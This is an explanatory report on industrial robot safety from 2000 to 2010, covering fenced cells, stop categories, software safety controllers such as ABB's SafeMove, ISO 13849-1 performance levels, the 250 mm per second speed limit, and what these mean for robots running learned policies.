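# Physical robot safety from 2000 to 2010 and what it implies for robots that learn

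## How were people kept safe from robots before 2000?

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools. The first one in an American car plant started work in 1961, removing parts from a die-casting machine, and by the 1990s factories used such arms for welding, painting, assembly and loading other machines. The arms are fast, and some can lift heavy loads. *Taming the robot* (Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, 2006), an article by engineers at the robot maker ABB, gives the heaviest loads as 600 kg. Such an arm can injure people, chiefly by striking them or trapping part of the body against something solid. Until about 2000, robot safety depended on keeping people away from the arm whenever its motors had power. Over the next ten years, new standards, controllers and arms allowed some robots to work beside people. The question now is whether the methods of that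 decade still work for robots that learn their movements from data.

### The fenced cell

Industrial robots were usually installed in cells, each with an arm bolted to the floor, the machines it served, and a fence around them. A programmer guided the arm through the job while the controller stored the positions, and in production the arm replayed them. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes controllers that recorded the position of each axis 60 or more times a second during teaching and then retraced the same path. Sensors in the joints measured the arm's position and speed, but the arm usually had no way to detect people. At one Michigan die-casting plant in 1984, the program had 27 steps and took about a minute. The arm pulled a casting from the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and set it in a trimming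 press, and it would have made the same motions with someone standing in the way.

Fences kept people away from working robots. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) call for a barrier that nobody can get through, over, under or around, with a gate whose switch stops all automatic operation when the gate opens. To restart the robot, someone must close the gate and also operate a control outside the fence. According to Kock and colleagues, European and North American rules treated even an unlikely fault in the controller as a risk, so the gate had two separate switches and circuits. If one failed, the other still shut the robot down. Where a fence was impractical, a light curtain (a row of light beams) or a pressure-sensitive mat could trigger the same stop. In 1987 OSHA did not recommend ultrasonic, radio or laser detectors unless an analysis of the particular use supported them,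 because they could not yet detect people well enough.

Mechanical stops on the axes, or cams that tripped position switches, restricted the arm to part of its reach. OSHA defines these limiting devices as independent of the robot's programs, so a programming mistake could not carry the arm past them. The hardware was expensive and awkward to change. Robin Schmidt, an engineer at ABB, told the trade magazine Assembly that hard stops and limit switches were common on the main axis but usually impractical at the wrist.

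Teaching was the weak point of this arrangement because the programmer often had to stand close to the arm, with the usual safeguards switched off, to see where the gripper met the part. One remaining protection was a speed limit of 250 mm per second. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at that limit the arm carries one sixty-fourth of the energy it has in the same pose at 2 m per second. The only other protection was a hold-to-run switch, or enabling device, on the handheld control called the teach pendant. The robot moved only while the programmer held the switch. A frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it, so the later three-position switch stops the robot on either release or a hard squeeze. The 2012 US robot standard requires that type, according to OSHA's current guidance, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*.

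### Stopping the arm

Opening the gate causes a protective stop, which the safety system triggers to protect a person. An emergency stop is triggered by a person, usually by hitting a red button. Either stop can be category 0 or category 1. In a category 0 stop, the safety circuit immediately cuts power to the motors, and mechanical brakes grip the joints. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest under control before the power is cut.

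Cutting the power immediately relies on the fewest parts and works even if the controller has failed. However, OSHA warned in 1987 that a plain power cut might let the arm drop or fling its workpiece, and favoured braking that counteracts the arm's inertia. Controlled braking avoids these hazards but relies for a moment longer on a controller that may be faulty, so designers usually add a timer that cuts the power regardless.

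After either kind of stop, the robot had no power. Michael Gerstenberger of the robot maker KUKA told Assembly that an operator could safely interact with a robot only when it was parked with its drive power off. Each visit to the cell therefore reduced production time. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay on and hold the arm still while the safety system monitors it for movement. The safety controllers of the 2000s made this kind of stop practical for robots.

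The stop at the gate is a safety function, meaning a function of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The emergency stop and the enabling switch are others. If these functions work, the welding program in a fenced cell can contain errors without endangering anyone outside. Engineers could therefore concentrate on a small number of simple circuits and hold the complicated software to ordinary quality standards. They call a function safety-rated when it is designed and assessed to keep dangerous failures below a stated rate.

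### Risk assessment

A risk assessment determines which safeguards a robot cell needs. Under OSHA's current guidance, assessors first identify the robot's intended use, its foreseeable misuse and the space it will occupy. They then list every task that anyone will perform there, even changing a lamp above the cell, and the hazards of each task. They estimate the risk from each hazard's severity and likelihood, choose measures against it, and check that the measures work.

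Designers apply safety measures in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine or the layout, then guard against whatever hazard is left, and rely on warnings, training and protective equipment only for what the guards don't cover. Removing the hazard comes first because, unlike a warning, it protects people even if they aren't paying attention.

A death at the Michigan plant shows what can happen when a cell depends on the last of these. On July 21, 1984, an operator with 15 years' experience in die casting entered the running robot's space, possibly to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the arm swung round and pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to block erratic movements. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. Co-workers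 tried several times to free him with a teach pendant and failed. The director of manufacturing finally freed him with a pendant from another robot, but the operator died five days after the accident.

Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated the case for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). They thought the man's behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had taken a week's training course and colleagues had warned him to stay out. But their description of the cell suggests a different cause. The barrier was a pair of horizontal rails with open gaps of 81 and 48 cm at the ends, and neither the operator nor the management had noticed that the pole created a place where someone could be crushed. An assessor following the prescribed order would have removed the pole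 and closed the gaps before considering training. The investigators recommended against such poles, and the company replaced the rails with a fence.

The argument over behaviour has continued. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 and named unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237. They also examined three companies' risk assessments, found that none evaluated operators' personal traits, and concluded that future ones should. Asking how tired or hurried people act is a good way to find hazards, but the answers are a poor reason to blame the operator. If workers in many plants reach into running cells to clear jams year after year, the designer can foresee it and has to allow for it.

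OSHA advises assessing even identical robots in the same plant separately, because their paths, workpieces and surroundings may differ. This method requires knowing what path the arm will follow.

### Who was hurt, and when

Fences did little to protect people whose work took them inside, and most of the people in the accident records belong to this group. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Robert Williams was the first person known to have been killed by a robot, at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. The arm kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. NIOSH, on the information it then had, described the Michigan death of 1984 as the first documented American case, which suggests how poor the early records were.

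In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, the fullest American count, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths. Thirty-four involved stationary robots. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it struck the victim, and at least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and thinks the total is probably too low. NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, as EHS Today reported, and the difference shows how much the count depends on the definition of a robot. Both figures come to roughly two deaths a year.

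The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Risk per robot therefore probably fell, but nobody can say by how much because the records do not include how many hours people spent near robots.

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) cites a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union. The report's raw data indicate that most injuries involved clamping, where part of the body is trapped between the robot and something that does not give way. Similarly, in the Korean data, Lee and colleagues classed 191 of their 369 accidents (52%) as people caught or crushed and 134 (36%) as collisions. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31%, but the head and face made up another 24%.

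OSHA has long held, citing Swedish and Japanese studies, that many accidents happen outside normal operation. That is true, but many also happen during it. Of 36 Swedish accidents that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 15 happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal running. In Korea, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, although the operation accidents typically involved irregular jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

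Most robot injuries are much less serious than these. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as from lifting robot parts, rather than for being hit by a robot. The study also assigns three quarters of the claims to collaborative applications, but its definition includes assembly, material handling and welding, so the figure is not a count of injuries from arms built to limit their force. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues analysed 77 severe accidents reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022, and recommended that measures acting after contact focus on finger amputations.

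### Fixed programs and learned policies

Everything described so far was designed for an arm that replays a program. A learned policy, by contrast, is a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error, that turns sensor readings into robot motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions.

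Suppose a robot has to unload tins from a box. With a fixed program, an engineer teaches the arm a point above the box, a point where the gripper closes and a point over the conveyor, and the arm passes through the same three points all day. If the box arrives ten centimetres to the left, the gripper still closes at the taught point and misses the tin. A learned policy computes each movement from new camera images, so the arm can follow the box to its new place. It may take a path that no engineer has programmed or seen. With a VLA, a worker could also change the motion by adding an instruction to take out the dented tins first.

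Fixed programs can surprise people too. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, and that one stored program may call up another by mistake. Still, an engineer can list a program's branches, run each one slowly and write down the hazards. A learned policy has no such list, so a risk assessment can't start from a known path. Fences, mechanical stops and gate switches work the same way with a learned policy as with a fixed program.

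### Milestones, 2000 to 2010

The International Organization for Standardization published the decade's main robot standard in June 2006, replacing a version from 1992 (ISO, 2006). It covers only industrial robots and excludes service and consumer products, although household robots were already on sale by then.

| Date | Area | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Household robots | iRobot puts the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, on sale. |
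| 2003 | Warehouse robots | Mick Mountz founds Kiva Systems, whose mobile robots carry shelves to workers. |
| 2004 | Research arms | Two research groups publish flexible-joint designs and estimates of head injury from robot impacts, as Haddadin and colleagues recount. |
| June 2006 | Standards | ISO publishes ISO 10218-1:2006, on the safety of industrial robots. |
| 2006 | Standards | ISO 13849-1:2006 introduces performance levels, grades from a to e for the reliability of safety functions. |
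| 2006 | Controllers | Kock and colleagues present SafeMove, ABB's safety controller for robots. |
| 2007 | Research arms | Haddadin and colleagues publish crash tests of a lightweight arm from DLR, the German aerospace centre. |
| 2007 | Standards | The United States adopts the new ISO standard as ANSI/RIA/ISO 10218-1-2007, the designation given by Assembly. |
| 2008 | Arms without a fence | The Danish company Universal Robots sells its first UR5 arm. |

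## How did software come to be trusted to stop a robot?

In 2000, the circuit that stopped a robot when someone opened its safety gate normally contained no software. By 2010, several robot makers were selling controllers in which software triggered the stop. The change depended on designs that could detect faults in the computer, and on standards that limited how often a dangerous fault could go undetected.

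### Why safety circuits were hard-wired

In a traditional gate circuit, the motors draw their power through relays. In each relay, an electromagnet holds a pair of contacts closed against a spring. Opening the gate interrupts the current to the electromagnet, so the spring pulls the contacts apart and the motors lose power. A broken wire or a dead power supply has the same effect. The main dangerous fault is the contacts welding together, and a second relay in series guards against it.

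A microprocessor can fail in far more ways, and some of them leave an output switched on. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, explains that engineers found such failures hard to anticipate without sophisticated self-monitoring. Early programming tools also gave them little control over who could edit a safety program. Programs also contain errors. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, cite an estimate of about 25 per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. An error can have no effect for years until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it.

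American rules reflected this distrust. According to Control Design's *There's safety in machines*, the 1997 edition of NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, required hard-wired electromechanical parts for any emergency stop that cut the power immediately, but allowed software to take part in controlled stops. Many engineers were stricter than the standard. Their rule, as Christopher describes it, was to hard-wire everything connected with safety.

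Hard-wiring made machines awkward to run. Each safe output needed its own duplicated wiring, so designers usually wired machines to cut power to many devices at once. Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at General Motors, gave Christopher the example of a worker who breaks a light curtain at a bad moment in the cycle. The whole machine stops, and the operators may have to scrap parts, return the tooling to its starting position and work through the sequence again. A programmable system could cut power only to the devices that endangered the worker.

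### The standards that admitted software

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000. Automation World's *Safety in Programmable Applications* explains that the standard covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, whatever their use. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with a lower permitted failure rate at each higher level. Few ordinary computers could meet its requirements. Automation World answered "Definitely not" to the question of whether safety interlocks could now run through Windows 2000.

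In the United States, the 2002 edition of NFPA 79 kept the rule that immediate emergency stops be hard-wired, but added an exception for electronic logic and networks that a testing body had listed for the purpose. Christopher reprints the conditions. After any single failure, the system had to shut down in a safe state, stay down until someone repaired the fault, and not start up unexpectedly after the repair. It also had to give people the same protection as hard-wired parts. Its designers had to follow an approved standard, and an annex referred them to IEC 61508. Electromechanical parts still had to make the final break in the power supply.

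In Control Design's *NFPA 79*, Tammy Forman, a safety engineer at DaimlerChrysler, said that few American machine builders were using programmable safety systems a year after the new rules permitted them, because conforming to the rules took so much care.

In Europe, the older standard EN 954-1 sorted safety circuits into five categories by their structure and their behaviour after a fault. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, the spread of programmable electronics forced a thorough revision. The revised standard, ISO 13849-1:2006, was published that November. It kept the categories and added performance levels, each of which corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. It was also the first version to set requirements for software.

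The British committee voted against the standard because it feared that designers would use it to build complex programmable systems with inadequate safety. The foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2007), records the vote and recommends the standard mainly for simple systems.

ISO 10218-1:2006, the robot standard, had appeared in June of the same year. In Assembly's *How 'Safe Motion' Works With Robots*, Gil Dominguez of the safety-equipment company Pilz said the standard let a robot stay in automatic mode with its motors powered while someone worked beside it. The robot could keep moving at a limited speed, or hold still while the person worked on a part in its gripper. Jeff Fryman, who directed standards development at the American robot industry association, told Assembly that the full benefits were still five to ten years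 away and advised factories not to start taking down their fences.

### How SafeMove works

ABB's SafeMove, which Kock and colleagues presented in 2006, is a separate safety computer inside the robot controller's cabinet. The controller plans the motion and drives the motors, and the safety computer checks what the arm actually does.

The check begins with the position sensors on the motors. The robot controller uses the same sensors to move the arm, so a faulty one could give both computers a wrong position. The safety computer therefore tests whether the readings are plausible, using a separate model of the arm's mechanics and the motor control loop's normal behavior. For example, a reading that put the elbow 30 degrees from where it was a millisecond earlier would have to be wrong.

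From the motor positions, the safety computer calculates where the arm is. Take a simplified arm with two links, 1.0 m and 0.8 m long, that moves in a horizontal plane. If the first link stands at an angle θ₁ to the x axis and the elbow bends by a further θ₂, the tool's position along that axis is

x = 1.0 cos θ₁ + 0.8 cos(θ₁ + θ₂).

With θ₁ at 0° and θ₂ at 90°, x is 1.0 m. If the elbow straightens to 30°, x grows to 1.69 m. The same principle applies to a real arm, which has six joints and moves in three dimensions. Speed is the change in position divided by the time it took, so a tool that moves 1 mm in 4 milliseconds is travelling at 250 mm per second.

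The safety computer then compares the position and speed with limits set by an engineer. If the permitted zone ends at 1.5 m, the arm in the example has left it. The data sheet, ABB's *SafeMove* (2010), lists up to eight zones. Each can be any height and has three to eight corners when seen from above, and the engineer can require the tool to stay inside or outside it. A separate function limits the speed of the tool, the wrist flange and the elbow to a chosen maximum, which can be no higher than 250 mm per second.

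If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety computer triggers a protective stop. The engineer chooses between category 0, which cuts the power at once, and category 1, which brakes the arm under control and then cuts the power. According to Kock and colleagues, the robot halts within fractions of a second. It still moves during that time, so the engineer has to leave room between the edge of the zone and the nearest person.

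The stop depends on the mechanical brakes on the motors, and a worn brake may go unnoticed until someone needs it. SafeMove therefore tests the brakes automatically at intervals. Such tests usually close a brake and drive the motor against it. If the motor turns, the brake is slipping.

The safety computer could also have the wrong position for the arm. If its record of one joint were off by a few degrees, it would enforce every zone in the wrong place while all its calculations appeared correct. To detect this, the installer mounts a simple switch inside the cell, and the robot presses it, typically every 24 hours. If the arm reaches the switch at the position stored in the safety computer, the arm position recorded in both computers matches the real one. Kock and colleagues say that the check is necessary after a power cut and at the start of each shift, and that it can be combined with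 routine jobs such as cleaning the tool.

These functions replaced much of the hardware described in the previous section. SafeMove could limit all six axes, even in the wrist. A factory could move its fence closer to the robot because these limits kept the arm from using its full reach. SafeMove could also monitor the direction of a tool. If a robot tilted a high-pressure water jet too far from vertical, the system would shut down both the arm and the jet, so the cell needed less shielding.

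### FANUC and KUKA

FANUC's equivalent is Dual Check Safety, which also checks position and speed and lets an engineer switch zones on and off as the task changes. It replaces limit switches, and Darren Whittall of FANUC UK estimated in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Putting safety first* (2014) that this could halve the hardware cost of a small cell with several safety devices. That is a seller's estimate, but the potential saving helps explain why factories wanted the software.

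Michael Gerstenberger told Assembly that KUKA's system also reads the standard position sensors, but that several microprocessors monitor them and check one another's results. If one processor malfunctions, the others command a stop and switch off the drive power. KUKA promoted the system for loading stations, where the arm waits with its motors on while a worker places a part. According to Gerstenberger, the arm will stay still even if the program contains an error or the robot controller malfunctions. KUKA also used the system for hand guiding, in which a worker leads the arm by touch and the safety system limits the arm's speed.

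Other makers duplicated more of the hardware. Jerry Hendrickson of Adept Technology told Assembly magazine that a safe system needed a second set of position sensors with their own connections. The second set adds parts but removes the shared sensor as a weak point.

### How two channels catch a fault

A safety function has an input (such as a sensor), logic, and an output that cuts the power. Engineers call this chain a channel. With only one channel, a single failed part can disable the whole function. A second channel has its own logic and its own way of cutting the power, so either channel can stop the robot alone.

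Suppose that processor A develops a fault and keeps reporting that the arm is at 1.2 m, while processor B calculates 1.6 m. The processors compare results many times a second, so they detect the mismatch and stop the robot. The comparison doesn't show which result is right, but it doesn't have to, because stopping is safe in either case. An aircraft's flight computer could not use this method so simply, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

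If the fault is at the output, such as channel A's power contact welding shut, channel B's contact still opens and the robot stops. The system then detects that A's contact has not moved and prevents a restart until someone repairs it. Without that check, the robot would keep running with only one working contact, and a second fault could leave no contact able to cut the power.

Adding a second channel makes a dangerous failure roughly 10,000 times less likely, if the channels fail independently and a perfect test finds every fault once a day. According to Hauke and colleagues, ISO 13849-1 grades a channel by its mean time to dangerous failure, and 30 years is enough for the top grade. That is one failure in about 263,000 hours, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the chance that a given channel fails on a given day is about 9 in 100,000. The chance that both fail on the same day is the square of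 that, about 8 in a billion, or roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Real systems do much worse than this because some causes disable both channels together. An overvoltage in a shared power supply can damage two processors at once, and so can heat or dirt. If only 2% of a channel's dangerous failures have a shared cause, they add 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, about 200 times the rate of independent double failures. According to Hauke and colleagues, a share of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of the second channel.

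The standard therefore gives points for measures against failures with a shared cause and requires at least 65 out of 100. Separating the two channels' wiring earns 15 points, and using different technology or designs for them earns 20. Robin Schmidt of ABB described a system to Assembly that used two different types of microprocessor with different operating systems, running alongside the ordinary motion controller. Running two copies of a program on one processor would give less protection, because a hardware fault could corrupt both.

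Most designs of this kind belong to category 3 or 4. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must detect single faults where reasonably practicable. Category 4 requires more thorough detection, so that undetected faults cannot accumulate and disable the safety function.

### Performance levels as failure rates

Under ISO 13849-1, how reliable a safety function has to be depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine a required performance level (PL) from a to e. The 2011 edition of the robot standard set the requirement for industrial robots at PL d with a category 3 structure.

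Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that would prevent the safety function from working. The last two columns of the table apply that limit to robots that run all 8,760 hours of the year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | One robot: about one failure in | 10,000 robots: failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years | 8,760 |
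| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 876 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years | 263 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years | 88 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years | 9 |

At the PL d ceiling, one robot has a dangerous failure about once in 114 years, and a fleet of 10,000 has about 88 a year. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate over a service life of 20 years, so the 114 years don't predict how long the parts will last. A good PL d system may fail only a tenth as often as the ceiling allows. The figures apply to only one safety function, and a robot has several.

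Designers calculate these rates rather than counting accidents. They take failure data for each part from its manufacturer or a database and combine them according to the circuit's structure. Where the data do not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, they assume that half are dangerous. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the result can only be an approximation, although the standard's simplified method errs on the safe side.

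A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work if someone needed it. It leads to an injury only if the need arises before anyone finds the fault, a person is within reach, and the arm hits or traps that person hard enough to do harm.

Some safety functions are needed more often than others. Workers may open a gate many times in a shift, but an arm running a well-tested program should almost never leave its zone. Suppose that each arm would leave its zone once in 1,000 hours if nothing stopped it, and that a failed monitor goes unnoticed for 24 hours. Only about two of the fleet's 88 monitor failures a year would then coincide with an arm moving out of its zone. If each arm would leave its zone every hour, nearly all 88 would. Since the monitors fail equally often in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the program that moves the arm.

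### What the certificate covers

When a testing body certifies a system such as SafeMove to PL d, it certifies the monitor, which consists of the sensors, the safety computer and the circuit that cuts the power. It has found that together these parts will enforce a set limit with a stated reliability. The certificate does not cover the program that moves the arm, which can contain errors and which a technician can rewrite every week without affecting the certificate.

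A software safety monitor works only if the robot's program cannot interfere with it. Under the rules Hauke and colleagues set out for separating the two, ordinary software must never overwrite a safety variable, and a safety signal must always take priority over an ordinary one. SafeMove lets the robot's program read the state of the safety inputs and outputs, but keeps the limits on a separate computer.

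The same reasoning applies if a learned policy replaces the program. The monitor compares the motor positions with its limits, and its calculations are the same whether an engineer or a neural network chose the motion. A factory could put a learned policy on a robot with SafeMove, and the zones and speed limits would be as reliable as before. However, the certificate would not cover whether the policy's motion inside those limits was safe. With a fixed program, the engineer who wrote and tested it could judge this.

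SafeMove measures where the arm is but not whether people are nearby, so another device, such as a gate switch or a laser scanner, has to detect them. Chris Anderson of the robot maker Motoman told Assembly that a fence's most important job is to keep people out, and that fences would remain one of the most cost-effective safeguards.

### What the failure rate leaves out

A monitor enforces whatever limits an engineer has entered. If the engineer draws a zone half a metre too wide, the safety computer will allow the arm to go half a metre too far. SafeMove calculates the tool's position from dimensions in its settings, so if someone later fits a longer gripper without updating them, the end of the gripper can extend beyond the zone without causing a stop.

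Mistakes like these may matter more than broken parts. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving various kinds of control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of them and changes after commissioning in another 20%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. A failure-rate calculation would have missed most of these causes. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintains that its findings still apply.

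Kock and colleagues write, without giving figures, that most accidents with machines result from disabled safety equipment, because workers take calculated risks to save time. Moving safety functions into software created a new way to disable them, since someone could now widen a zone at a keyboard instead of unbolting a switch. ABB's engineers doubted that passwords would stay secret on a factory floor, so they combined a configuration tool with restricted access and a separate activation code.

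Design errors are the hardest to express as a rate. Parts wear out at random, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Two channels built to the same faulty specification will both give the same wrong result. The standards deal with this by requiring designers to write a specification, have it reviewed, test each module and document every change. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the most favourable failure figures do not help if the designers have overlooked something fundamental. The British objection in 2006 was also based on this problem, because it is harder to show that no such mistake remains in more complex software.

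### The 2025 robot standard

ISO published a third edition of the robot standard in February 2025. The European Union listed it as a harmonised standard in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer that follows it can therefore presume that its robots meet those safety requirements of EU machinery law that the standard covers.

Earlier editions set the same requirements for every industrial robot, whatever its weight. The new edition divides robots into two classes, which *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) examines in detail. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The robot must meet all three limits through its construction. A stronger robot whose safety software holds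 it to 50 newtons does not qualify, because the software could fail. All other robots are Class II.

Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve. The maximum rate of dangerous failures at PL b is ten times that at PL d. The reasoning is that an arm this weak can do little harm even when a safety function fails. But the class describes the arm without a tool. If a company fits a blade or a welding torch to a Class I robot, the application may need PL c or d. Ferraro and colleagues note that a stop at PL b in series with one at PL c counts as PL b at most, when only the levels are known. The company that assembles the cell then has to add a separate safety function or choose a better robot.

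Class II robots still need PL d, but manufacturers can now reach it either by keeping the category 3 structure or by showing a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would mean about 39 failures a year among 10,000 robots. The second option lets them use category 2, in which a single channel performs the safety function and separate equipment tests it. A fault can go unnoticed between tests, so the usual calculation for category 2 assumes either that the tests run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or that a test at the moment of need can stop the machine in time. If a designer relies on frequent tests, a robot that keeps reaching its limits could need the safety function too often for the calculated rate to hold.

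ISO 10218-2:2025, the companion standard for complete robot cells, gives each safety function a default level. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop needs PL d and an emergency stop PL c. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

Cybersecurity is new in this edition. A zone stored in a computer might be changed over a network, unlike a mechanical stop bolted to an axis. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) limits the new rules to cybersecurity that affects the robot's safety. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, manufacturers must assess the threats to the robot, secure its communication interfaces, check the identity of users, and encrypt communications where the assessment shows a need. The standard also provides for checksums on the safety settings.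 A checksum is a short number calculated from all the settings together, so changing a zone or a speed limit will almost certainly change the number. An inspector can compare it with the one recorded when the cell was approved.

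## How fast may a robot move near a person?

A safety controller can enforce a speed limit, but an engineer has to choose it. For an arm close to a person, the usual choice has been 250 mm per second, about a sixth of a brisk walking pace. The limit originally applied while a programmer was teaching the robot, and the 2006 robot standard extended it to robots running automatically. A robot that moves faster near people needs sensors that detect them early enough for it to stop.

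### Where 250 mm per second came from

The American robot standard of 1986 recommended that a robot move no faster than 10 inches per second during teaching, on the reasoning that a person can get away from a slow robot. OSHA's guidelines gave the limit as 250 mm per second a year later. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) describes what happens in the time needed to stop an unexpected movement. The programmer notices the movement, decides what to do and operates a switch, then the controller reacts and the brakes stop the arm. Etherton wanted the distance the arm covers in that time to be too short for it to crush the programmer against a fixed object. The paper suggests 250 mm per second as a speed at which people can recognise a hazard and react.

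If the whole sequence takes one second, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels at most 25 cm, and a person can usually step back that far. At 2 m per second it could travel 2 m. Yamaha's manual for its RCX221 robot controller tells operators they can easily avoid the robot at up to 250 mm per second. It also lets them cancel the limit while inside the fence, "provided you take responsibility for your own safety".

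Experiments suggest that 250 mm per second is too fast for people who cannot stop the robot themselves. *Étude sur la sécurité des machines lors des interventions* (Chinniah, Aucourt and Bourbonnière, 2015) reviews two studies in which people did a simulated job inside a robot's enclosure while the robot made random errors. In 1991, Beauchamp and colleagues concluded that 250 mm per second was acceptable only if the worker held a pendant with an enabling switch, and recommended 170 mm per second otherwise. Few pendants had such a switch at the time. Kuivanen and colleagues, whose subjects had no pendant, found that collisions became significantly more common above 150 mm per second.

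A slow speed also does little to protect someone who has no room to escape. Chinniah and colleagues describe a 2013 accident in Quebec in which a worker freed a jammed cart at the entrance to a shot-blasting machine, and the overhead conveyor started again. It moved at 230 mm per second, which is below the robot speed limit. Within six seconds, the next cart had trapped her against the machine's open doors, and she died.

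Standards for other machines often set much lower limits. Chinniah and colleagues list 10 mm per second for hydraulic press brakes, which bend sheet metal, and 8 mm per second for some printing machines. Workers' hands are often close to the moving parts of these machines. A gap of 50 mm closes in a fifth of a second at 250 mm per second, but in five seconds at 10 mm per second. A robot's gripper can close a similar gap against a table or fixture, yet all six robots the researchers saw in factories had a limit of 250 mm per second for work inside the fence. All six also had hold-to-run controls.

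### The three figures of 2006

The new robot standard renamed the "slow speed" limit "reduced speed", according to *News About Changes in Robot Standards* from A3, the American automation industry's association. The speed itself stayed the same, but the limit was applied more widely. In Assembly magazine, Michael Gerstenberger gave 250 mm per second or less as an example of the limit for KUKA's hand guiding, which runs in automatic mode.

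ISO 10218-1:2006 set three limits for collaborative operation, in which people and a working robot share a space. Haddadin and colleagues give them as a maximum speed of 0.25 m per second at the tool or its mounting flange, a maximum dynamic power of 80 W, and a maximum static force of 150 N. They say a robot has to meet only one of these limits.

The three limits are far from equivalent. Mechanical power is force multiplied by speed, so an arm moving at the speed limit of 0.25 m per second could push with 320 N, more than twice the force limit of 150 N, before it reached the power limit of 80 W. Likewise, an arm pushing with 150 N could move at 0.53 m per second, more than twice the speed limit, before it reached 80 W.

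The speed limit alone does not limit force. A large welding robot moving at 0.25 m per second could still crush someone against a wall. The power limit does not cover a stalled arm, like the one in the Michigan death of 1984, because a stationary arm delivers no mechanical power however hard it presses. Only the force limit restricts how hard such an arm can press.

After crash tests with several robots, Haddadin and colleagues called the figures unnecessarily restrictive. The speed limit certainly slows factory work. A one-metre movement takes at least four seconds at the limit of 250 mm per second, and about half a second at 2 m per second.

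ISO 10218-2:2025 still defines reduced speed as no more than 250 mm per second for accessible moving parts, according to a passage that a robot user quotes in the forum thread *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*. That wording covers an exposed elbow as well as the tool.

### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The robot can run fast while people are far away, because safety now depends on a minimum distance rather than on their reactions. ISO's technical specification TS 15066 (2016) calls this minimum the protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. It may be fixed or vary with the speeds of the robot and the person.

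Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula then proposed for the specification. They worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was helping to write it. In words, the formula is:

protective distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

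The reaction time runs from when the person comes within the distance to when the robot begins to brake. The robot continues at full speed during that time, and the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and an outstretched arm that the sensor may miss. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the published version, which has six terms because it lists the allowances separately.

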